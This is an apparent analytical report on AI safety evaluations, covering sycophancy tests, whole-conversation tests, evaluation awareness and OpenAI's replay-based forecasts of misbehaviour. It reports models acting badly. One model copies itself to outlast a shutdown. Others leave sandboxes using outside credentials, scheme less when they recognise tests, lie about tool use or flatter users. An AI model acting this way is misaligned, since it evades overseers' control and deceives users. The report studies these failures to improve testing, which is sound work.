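The tests correctly showed that the new version was better in all three areas. For self-harm, the improvement was about the same size in the tests as in production, though the production figure also reflects other safeguards. In the other two areas, the share of the old failures that remained was about three times as high in production as in the tests. Some mismatch is unsurprising, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and says that their error rates don't represent ordinary use.

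Outside clinicians saw a smaller improvement, judging that the new GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the area. Their baseline was a different model from the table's, so the results don't contradict each other. But two clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% if each had tossed a coin. The automated scores follow one written definition of a good answer, but experts don't fully agree on what a good answer is.

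All of these figures describe the model's answers. They don't measure whether the people who received those answers fared any better. Similarly, the medical records of the patients in Nairobi improved without a clear improvement in their health.

Evidence on sycophancy is patchy. Techzine reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, Anthropic's Claude models were also regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed a simulated user's delusions. Sycophancy therefore doesn't depend on one company's thumbs-up data. Anthropic later reported that its 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on automated tests of sycophancy and encouragement of delusions.

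That is a large fall, but OpenAI used its own measure and compared only its own models. It warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, because its definitions and tools keep changing. Newer models therefore probably flatter less than GPT-4o did in April 2025, but it is hard to say by how much.

### Testing a whole conversation

A test with single prompts could have caught the crudest flattery in the April update, but it would be less likely to catch a model that gradually comes to agree with a false belief over an hour of conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in its first account that it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

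Anthropic's results on suicide and self-harm show how much the format of a test can matter. In one test, the model answered a single message that involved clear risk. In another, it held a longer simulated conversation. In a third, it took over partway through an older conversation:

| Model | Single message | Longer conversation | Taking over an older conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
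| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The figures are the share of appropriate responses. On single messages, the three models were within 1.5 points of each other and all looked nearly perfect. In the longer conversations, Opus 4.1 failed three times as often as Opus 4.5. A developer that ran only the single-message test would have missed the size of the problem and most of the later improvement.

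Length alone could explain some of the drop, because a longer conversation has more replies that can go wrong. If each of Opus 4.1's replies had a 2.8% chance of being bad, and one bad reply failed the whole conversation, the success rate would fall to 56% after about 20 replies. If the conversations were shorter than that, the scenarios must have been harder or the model's replies must have got worse as the conversation went on.

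The design of *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, can help tell these explanations apart. One AI model plays a user who puts pressure on the companion, and another judges the dialogue. The researchers generate 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths: one, three, five and seven turns. If every reply had the same 3% risk of being unsafe, the share of unsafe dialogues should be about 3%, 9%, 14% and 19%. A steeper rise would suggest that the companion's behaviour deteriorates under pressure.

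In November 2026 Anthropic recommended whole-conversation tests to other developers in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide drawn from its own experience. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the guide's warning that people get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Business Standard describes one of the guide's examples, in which a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems harmless by itself, but together they show that the user is looking for vulnerable people.

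Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to each of the tested model's replies. A conversation counts as failed if any of those replies is inappropriate. This rule makes sense when one bad answer can do serious harm, but it automatically lowers scores as conversations get longer, so testers should compare models only on conversations of the same length.

The guide also criticises refusal rates. A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score, but would abandon people who needed support. Anthropic therefore wants developers to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers. Refusal rates are even less useful for measuring sycophancy, because a model shouldn't refuse to tell someone whether their plan is good. A sycophancy test must also include users who are right, or a model that contradicts everyone will get a perfect score.

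It also needs a measure of how much agreement is normal, since a kind friend validates people too. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) addresses this in conversations where people reveal personal matters. It applies existing tests to each turn, including one for sycophancy, and uses the same three AI judges to score replies by human supporters.

Conversation tests are spreading slowly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes tests of user wellbeing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, written after the release of GPT-6.2, lists longer interactions among the areas where the company is still expanding its tests. Telos's *The Oldest Failure Mode in Chatbot Safety Still Isn't Fixed* reports a five-turn test of 12 models in May 2026, in which a user began to show real distress during a harmful role-play. Four models reliably dropped the role, five carried on and three varied from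 run to run. This is weak evidence about the models in general, because Telos is a small laboratory and used a single scenario, but the variation between runs shows why each conversation should be run more than once.

These tests mostly rely on simulated users and AI judges. Simulated patients predicted poorly how real people would use medical advice, and simulated users in distress may be no better. An AI judge can also pass an answer that contains harmful information because it includes a warning, according to Business Standard's report on Anthropic's guide. Developers could check both against real conversations and human experts, but they would lose some of the speed that makes simulation attractive.

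### Did gradual release work?

OpenAI's defenders can point out that the company found the fault quickly, reversed the update and published an unusually frank explanation. On this view, iterative deployment worked as intended.

A critic would answer that OpenAI had tested the update on its users. Its own staff had warned it, and it had known about sycophancy for some time, so it could have looked for the fault before anyone outside the company used the update. The release also wasn't very gradual, since it went from a small trial to everyone in two days. The trial was supposed to protect the public, but its results were misleading.

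The critic is right about the release decision. A sycophancy test would have been a small burden compared with exposing hundreds of millions of people to the fault, and OpenAI conceded this through the changes it made. Quick reversal did limit the damage, as the defenders say, and developers will always need it for faults that nobody has thought to test for.

Withdrawing the update could only undo what had changed since the previous version. OpenAI could tell from complaints that the update was more sycophantic than the earlier model, but not whether the earlier model, which it restored, was safe for someone in crisis.

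## Alignment tests that models recognise as tests

The sycophancy tests that OpenAI added in 2025 are alignment tests, which measure what a model tends to do when it could do something worse. Many alignment tests stage a situation in which the model has a chance to deceive someone, cheat or exceed its authority. The results show how the model will behave in use only if it would act the same way in a real situation. Recent models can often tell staged situations from real ones, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness.

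### A staged chance to misbehave

In November 2026, the company Reflection published Beam, its first open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a typical alignment test. Beam gets a routine job and, while doing it, comes across a chance to weaken some control over itself, such as a scheduled shutdown or a required review. The job never requires Beam to touch that control. Another AI model simulates the tools and services around Beam for up to 60 turns, then grades the transcript from 1 (no violation) to 10 (complete violation). Reflection ran 16 scenarios 20 times each and counted grades of 7 or more as violations.

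Beam committed no violations in the scenarios about resisting shutdown or weakening oversight. But in one of three scenarios about staying active without permission, it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish its job, and it began copying itself elsewhere so that a copy could finish. It usually acknowledged beforehand that this wasn't allowed. The violation rate across the three scenarios was 30%, and all the violations occurred in this one. If a similar number of runs counted in each scenario, Beam did this in about 90% of the runs in this one.

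A low rate is harder to interpret than a high one. The model may have left the control alone because it respects controls of that kind. It may not have noticed the opportunity, which is why several of the models that Reflection compared with Beam scored zero in the copying scenario. Or it may have recognised the test and behaved better than it otherwise would.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give this last possibility a measure:

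evaluation differential = rate in test-like conditions − rate in conditions like real use

In their example, a model schemes, or covertly works against its developers' wishes, in 5% of test runs, and the developer will tolerate 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model passes the test but schemes in 25% of cases in real use, far above the limit.

A test score can differ from behaviour in use even when the model doesn't recognise the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute in which sycophancy scores changed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. If a sycophancy test contained only questions, and half of real messages weren't questions, its score would be about 12 points off from phrasing alone.

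### Asking a model whether it sees a test

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits Needham and colleagues with the first systematic measurement of this kind, in 2025. They tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. A model's result was the chance that it would give a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

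Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, some of them from newer tests. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models each scored higher than the same company's older models.

However, the answers depend heavily on the question. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind some benchmark tasks, it classed at most 5% of them as tests, but it classed over 89% as tests when they asked where the same tasks had come from. Both answers are reasonable, because many benchmarks consist of realistic work that nobody needs done. The choice of real transcripts also matters, because all the models rated real sessions with Claude as more lifelike than those with GPT or Gemini models. Changing the mixture can therefore change which model appears most aware of being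 tested.

Asking a model whether it is being tested may also make it more suspicious. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of agents' work into shutdown tests, used two AI judges that separated tests from real use very well, with a score of 0.94. Yet when the judges rated how likely each transcript was to be a test, on a scale from 0 to 1, real transcripts averaged 0.81 and actual tests 0.97. Anyone who saw only the 0.81 would think the judges had mistaken real use for testing, so testers need to compare ratings of tests with ratings of real use.

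Li and colleagues treat asking a model whether it is being tested as an upper limit on its ability to recognise tests, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has checked. Asking also can't show whether a model ever considers the question while it works.

### Searching what the model writes

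Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can search it for remarks about being tested. Claude 3 Opus made an early one in 2024, when it speculated that someone had inserted part of its task "to test if I was paying attention". The testing organisation Apollo Research later found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in scheming tests. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that that model's rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

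The remarks have remained common in later Claude models. Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. In November 2026, according to Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

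The number of remarks can rise for other reasons. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them. Beam made remarks more often when users tried to persuade it to bypass its safeguards, partly because it sometimes correctly pointed out what they were attempting.

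A more serious problem is that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues note that models that don't write out their reasoning mention testing less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest they are unaware of it. Models that do write out their reasoning can still omit something that affected their decision.

Except in the tests of attempts to get past Beam's safeguards, Beam mentioned testing about as often in Reflection's safety tests as in prompts based on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. This suggests that the tests weren't obviously artificial. But Reflection acknowledges that the comparison can't show whether Beam recognised a test without saying so. WildChat also isn't Beam's own traffic.

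### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for patterns that represent being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found such patterns on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Part of this difference may come from comparing coding tasks with ordinary chat, so real coding sessions would make a fairer comparison.

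Anthropic now also looks for these patterns in its automated behavioural audit, which tests a model in thousands of simulated scenarios. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

Later figures use a stricter definition, which cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have shaped something the model did. For Claude Opus 5, 32% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 43% for Mythos 5.2.

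These methods can detect recognition that a model doesn't mention, but they aren't always reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested some of them on a model built for the purpose. Their accuracy varied with the benchmark and the point in the text where the researchers took the reading, and many scores were close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Outside testers usually can't use these methods on leading models because developers don't give them the necessary access. Finding a pattern that represents a test also doesn't by itself show that the model would behave differently without that pattern.

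### How far recognition could distort a score

A simple calculation gives an idea of the possible damage. If a model recognises the test in a share a of runs,

measured rate = a × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − a) × rate when it doesn't

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of test runs, but never in runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43% of runs, it misbehaves in 5/0.57, or 8.8%, of the rest, which is within the 10% limit in Vishwarupe and colleagues' example. If it recognises 80% of runs, it misbehaves in 5/0.20, or 25%, of the rest, which is the rate in their example. The same score can therefore be acceptable or badly misleading, depending on how often the model recognises the test.

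If models sometimes recognise a test without saying so, the true distortion would be larger than this calculation suggests. The calculation also assumes that the scenarios a model recognises are otherwise similar to those it doesn't. In the audit of Mythos Preview, the model made clear remarks about testing mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those designed to hint at a test.

This also creates a problem for testers who discard the runs in which a model seems aware of being tested, as Reflection did with Beam. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of extreme scenarios and 2% of mild ones when it doesn't suspect a test. With 100 runs of each, the overall rate should be 11%. If the model recognises 80 of the extreme runs and none of the mild ones, discarding those 80 leaves about six violations in 120 runs, or 5%. The rate falls because the remaining runs include too few of the extreme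 scenarios, which matter most.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences. Such a model might be more careful in real use. Evaluators therefore need to measure the direction of the error as well as its size.

### Changing the model's awareness

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published some of the best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. After being trained not to scheme, their models took fewer covert actions in tests but also became more aware of being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues explain that covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. At least part of the improvement therefore seems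 to have depended on the models recognising the tests.

In one experimental training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. By the formula above, that rise could reduce measured misbehaviour by at most about a fifth, provided the researchers counted every time the model recognised a test. If measured misbehaviour falls by much more than that, either the training has worked or the model recognises more tests than the researchers counted.

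Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 by inhibiting its internal representations of being tested. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on the blog thezvi. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly helping with misuse and obeying harmful instructions in the system prompt, while the effects on other tests were limited. Li and colleagues cite further experiments, including some on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which changing such representations also changed safety-relevant behaviour.

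Anthropic offered two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse outside tests than its test scores suggest. Alternatively, wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. Similarly, a bank clerk who receives a strange request might wonder whether it is fraud or a training exercise, and would refuse either way.

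### Faults that the tests caught anyway

Models that recognise tests still misbehave in them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's evaluation awareness as significant. It also reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity represented these actions as transgressions while it took them.

Most doubts about test recognition don't undermine findings of bad behaviour like this one. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, its bad behaviour in a test is real. The main exception is a model that misbehaves because it thinks nothing is at stake. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a test can show that a model is capable of a behaviour even when it can't show how common the behaviour is.

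It is harder to know what to make of a model that stops misbehaving. Anthropic also tested its models on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by getting out of it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them. Later models did so less often:

| Model | Audit transcripts where awareness shaped a choice | Sandbox tasks where the model went outside |
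|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

The evidence favours a real improvement over growing awareness as the explanation for the drop. Opus 5.5's measured awareness was almost the same as Mythos 5.1's, yet it left the sandbox about one-sixth as often. Even if awareness always kept a model inside, the difference between 35% and 43% is far too small to account for a fall from 21% to 3.1%. But the awareness figures come from the audit, and the sandbox tasks may have been easier or harder to recognise as tests. Measuring awareness in the sandbox itself would be a better check.

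Anthropic doesn't treat a good audit as sufficient. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best audit scores of any model so far, and says the company had extended its tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. But Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models at "low". It had raised that estimate from "very low" shortly before, because of what its models did in cybersecurity evaluations.

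### Testing for the ingredients of scheming

Evaluators can depend less on how a model behaves in a staged scene by testing whether it has the abilities that scheming requires. A model that lacks them should be safe whether or not it recognises a test. In May 2024 Apollo Research designed "precursor" tests of this kind and used them in its assessment of GPT-4o. Some tested whether a model could reason about itself, for example by noticing that something was changing its output. Others tested whether it could keep track of what other people knew. In one of these, the model had to organise a party without letting the user find out the sex of their baby.

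In December 2024 Apollo Research published tests that measured scheming more directly than its earlier precursor tests, by giving models goals that conflicted with those of their developers or users. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) examines whether the precursor results had predicted the later ones. Each of 22 models took every test 100 times. The tests came in easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

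The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful for predicting results on the scheming tests, but the hard ones were uninformative or misleading. Apollo also looked for a warning level, a precursor score below which no model would do well on the scheming tests. The levels that worked were often so extreme that they were almost meaningless, and many others would have missed models that could scheme.

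Apollo Research thinks the hard precursor tests failed because each tended to depend on a single unusual insight. Even a very capable model might never think to check whether something was altering its output, and would then score zero. That score would be weak evidence of whether the model could deceive someone when it had a reason to.

The scheming tests also measured something besides ability. Scores on the precursor tests had a correlation of 0.82 with the models' general capability, compared with 0.41 for the scheming tests. General capability therefore accounted for about 67% of the variation in precursor scores (0.82 squared) and 17% of the variation in scheming scores (0.41 squared). Whether a model schemes depends partly on its tendencies, which a test of its abilities can't predict.

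Apollo calls this a small piece of evidence and warns against broad conclusions. It also compared one set of tests with another, so the result doesn't show how well either predicts behaviour in use. But developers would want an early-warning test to be reliable before basing safety decisions on it, and this one wasn't. Apollo recommends measuring the worrying behaviour directly where possible, but models may recognise those tests too.

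### How to tell whether recognition matters

Testers can find out whether signs of a test affect a model's behaviour by changing those signs while keeping the task the same. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose running each task once with its test-like features and again in a setting built to resemble real use. To check that the second version is realistic, people who don't know which is which try to tell the two apart. The tester then removes the test-like features one at a time to see which affect behaviour.

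If the model misbehaves equally often in both versions, recognition isn't distorting the result, even if the model remarks on the test every time. If it misbehaves more in the realistic version, the original score can't support a claim about real use. Telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate would take about 430 runs of each version, the same number as in a trial with people. Model runs cost much less, but building a convincing imitation of real use may still be expensive.

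A developer could distinguish between the two explanations of the Opus 4.6 result by repeating the experiment on requests from people who had really tried to misuse a model. If the model normally refused these requests but helped more often when the developer inhibited its representations of being tested, those representations were preventing real misuse as well as improving test results. If it already helped more often than in the staged tests, and inhibiting the representations made little difference, the tests had overstated its safety. Mowshowitz thought this shouldn't be very difficult to test.

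Developers don't always publish what outsiders would need to judge how awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. cheema complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of this effect. The 43% figure means that awareness influenced a choice, but the choice could have been better, worse or just different.

A developer could easily make the figures look better by training a model not to mention tests. The model would still recognise them, but the most accessible evidence of this would be gone. Anthropic instead tells its models that they may say when they suspect a test, but should behave as though the consequences might be real. If that training succeeds, awareness could keep rising without making tests less accurate. The paired comparisons are needed to check whether it has succeeded, because in an ordinary test a model that has only learned to appear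 consistent would give the same answers as one that is consistent.

Some testers avoid having to disguise a test by giving the model real responsibilities. Reflection, working with the testing company Andon Labs, has put Beam in charge of a vending business in Reflection's New York office, where Beam sets prices, finds suppliers and deals with customers. Spending caps and human approval of bank transfers limit the damage Beam can do, so Reflection counts what it attempts as well as what it achieves. The consequences are real, but one small business produces evidence slowly, and Beam may face few serious temptations while running it. OpenAI has replayed users' past conversations using a new model, which provides realistic cases in much larger numbers.

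## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, checked against real conversations

Replaying old conversations with a new model also gives the developer a forecast it can check. If the model misbehaves in 20 of 100,000 replayed conversations, the developer can predict about the same rate after release, then count how often the model misbehaves in real use.

Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, published in April 2024 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposed scoring developers on how well they predict their models' behaviour. In his example, a regulator writes new tests, describes them to the developer, and asks it to predict which ones its model will pass before anyone runs them. A developer that does little better than guessing probably doesn't understand how its test results carry over to new situations. The regulator might then ask for more tests, require closer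 monitoring or block the release.

Under Chan's proposal, a developer would only have to predict the results of more tests. Williams, Sheahan and their colleagues at OpenAI cite it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) and go further, forecasting how often models will misbehave in use. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

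### Replaying conversations with a new model

The team chooses messages at random from recent conversations with the model already in use. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest, including the old model's answer. The new model then writes its own answer, in conditions as close as possible to ChatGPT's.

Next, an automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't on OpenAI's list. The team adds any that matter, finalises the instructions for labelling each kind, and has GPT-5 Thinking label the answers. The share of answers with a given label is the forecast rate for that kind of misbehaviour. After the release, the team labels real conversations with the new model in the same way and compares the actual rate with the forecast.

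The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 faults. Eleven concerned content, such as hate or encouraging a user to depend emotionally on the model. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as making up a tool's output.

The forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying details. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, programming tools and conversations with attached files.

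### How far off the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues measure a miss as a ratio, because an error of 10 in 100,000 is trivial for a common fault and serious for a rare one:

error factor = the larger of (forecast / observed rate) and (observed rate / forecast)

A perfect forecast scores 1. If the observed rate is 20 in 100,000, forecasts of 10 and 40 in 100,000 both score 2. The team adds half a case to each count and one to each sample size to avoid dividing by zero when a fault never appears.

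The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases in 100,000 answers, but the observed rate was 35.2, an error factor of about 21. The forecast implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

Other forecasts were much better. This selection shows cases per 100,000 answers, with the error factor from the forecast beside the one from simply assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue:

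| Fault | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error of old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
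| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Five of the 20 forecasts missed by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Chan notes that a developer may harm society more by underestimating a danger than by overestimating one. But a regulator that punished only low forecasts would encourage developers to forecast too much misbehaviour, so he suggests also judging the reasoning behind a prediction.

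### Which faults will become more common

A developer may mainly want to know whether a fault will become more or less common. OpenAI usually tests this with difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models went wrong. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the replay on nine content faults across three releases. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

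Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so these predicted no change, which was counted as wrong. Excluding extremism, the replay was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. The replay still did better, but the results don't show that difficult prompts predict no better than a coin toss.

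Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues worked out the other nine when the real rates were already available. On GPT-5.4, the replay was right in all four cases and the prompts were right in two.

### Reusing the old rates did about as well

Across three releases and 20 faults, the forecasts correlated with the observed rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

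Replay predicted GPT-5.4's published rates of misbehaviour about as well as reusing GPT-5.2's rates did. The correlation was about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the old rates, and the median error factor was about 1.5 for both. Almost any sensible forecast will have a high correlation, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from model to model.

Before they saw the results, Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the replay would beat the old rates. To test it, they scored each forecast by how surprising the observed rate would be if the forecast were true:

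loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast, q is the observed share of answers with the fault, and a lower loss is better. The replay had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average loss was slightly higher. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the replay would occur by chance about two times in three.

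Common faults affect this average most. The replay did worse than the old rates overall, but it would have done better if fabricated facts had been left out. There is therefore no good evidence that the replay improved the forecasts overall, though the result doesn't show that it is useless. Chan suggests comparing a developer's predictions with those of people who know only basic facts about the model. The old rates serve as a similar minimum standard.

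Williams and colleagues point out that the replay did better where rates changed. For 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its error was smaller than the error from reusing the old rate, and this was true for only 3 of the other 9. But this split favours the replay, because the error from reusing an old rate equals the amount by which the rate changed. That error has to be large for the first group and small for the second.

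Before the release, a developer also can't know which rates will change, only where the forecast differs from the old rate. Going by the rounded figures for GPT-5.4, the forecast differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight faults. The real rate moved in the predicted direction for five of them.

Some of the forecast error comes from a consistent bias, which a developer could partly remove. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations with GPT-5.2, it found 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 answers, compared with a real rate of 56.0. The forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 was probably too low for the same reason. Comparing the two replays suggests that harassment would fall by 3%. Applying that change to GPT-5.2's real rate gives a forecast of 54.4, much closer to the 63.4 observed for GPT-5.4. For the nine content faults with published figures, this correction would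 have reduced the median error factor from about 1.5 to 1.25. This is encouraging, but it is easy to find a correction that works once the real rates are known.

### A forecast revised after the release

Registering a forecast in advance stops researchers from adjusting it to fit the outcome. OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release, and then measured real conversations from 12 to 26 March. It registered new forecasts on 20 April because it had since made the replay more realistic. Williams and colleagues say that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, and that the list of faults and the statistical tests stayed the same.

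The published forecasts are therefore the revised ones. The original forecasts, the only ones OpenAI made entirely before the release, weren't significantly more accurate than either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in their analysis. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 in 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse guide than they were. They had also made an error converting the difficult-prompt results into rates. Correcting both mistakes made the replay look worse. It still beat the difficult prompts on the final figures (p = 0.047), but they say this shouldn't count as confirmation, because they found and corrected the mistakes after seeing the outcomes.

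The estimates based on difficult prompts were also fairly easy to beat, because the team converted test scores into rates by fitting a line for each fault to the results of just three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 in 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4 in 100,000.

Williams and colleagues deserve credit for publishing corrections that hurt their own case. Two shorter accounts, OpenAI's announcement and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, give a rosier picture. Both report the replay's success on faults whose rates changed, but neither mentions that, overall, it predicted no better than the old rates.

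### Faults in the simulation and changes in what people ask

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real ChatGPT, or because people ask the new model for different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by using GPT-5.4 to replay its own real conversations. The model and the requests are the same as in real use, so any difference in misbehaviour rates beyond chance comes from the simulation. The difference between this replay's rates and the forecast rates shows the effect of using older requests.

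The two errors can partly cancel out. Suppose a fault occurs in 20 of every 100,000 real answers. Replaying the new conversations produces it in 10 of every 100,000, so the simulation is off by a factor of 2. Replaying the old conversations produces it in 15, because those requests provoke the fault 1.5 times as often. The forecast is then off by a factor of about 1.3, which is smaller than either the simulation error of 2 or the error of 1.5 from using old requests.

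For GPT-5.4, the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated answers with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, and says it has since fixed this. This is good news for the method, because a developer can improve its software more easily than it can predict what people will ask.

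### Rates that keep changing after release

Williams and colleagues also tracked how much each fault's rate varied from week to week while the same model was in use. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between successive models. Above the 75th percentile the reverse was true, so the largest changes came with new models.

Some of the weekly variation must be chance. The sample for GPT-5.1 had about 200,000 conversations over four weeks, or roughly 50,000 a week. A fault that occurs in 10 of 100,000 answers would appear about five times a week, and chance alone could easily make that three one week and seven the next. OpenAI also changed its system prompts and other settings between releases, so a model with the same name didn't always run under the same conditions.

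A developer can't learn much by comparing a typical fault's rate before and after a release. The observed rate of harassment rose from 56 to 63 in 100,000 with GPT-5.4. The new model may harass people slightly more, or users may have been ruder that month. The tripling of lies about tools is much more likely to be a lasting difference between the models. A developer can therefore learn about large changes within weeks of deployment, but a small change may never have been real, or may no longer hold by the time anyone acts on it.

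Unlike real use, the replay can give both models the same conversations, so changes in what people ask can't explain a difference between the models. Williams and colleagues think they should have used only the most recent conversations instead of ones from a long period, because the requests would have been closer to those the new model received.

Drift also limits the test of the forecasts, because the outcomes for GPT-5.4 come from a single fortnight that began about a week after the release. A different fortnight might have favoured the old rates or the replay more strongly.

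### Conversations that don't look like tests

Replaying real conversations avoids much of the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed ones. It gave the same label to 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests.

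The traditional tests were easy to spot because they contained exam-style questions or asked for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The team also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might be overseeing or judging it. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests. Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 1.2% to 26.8% of the test samples. The rates in the replay were all within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

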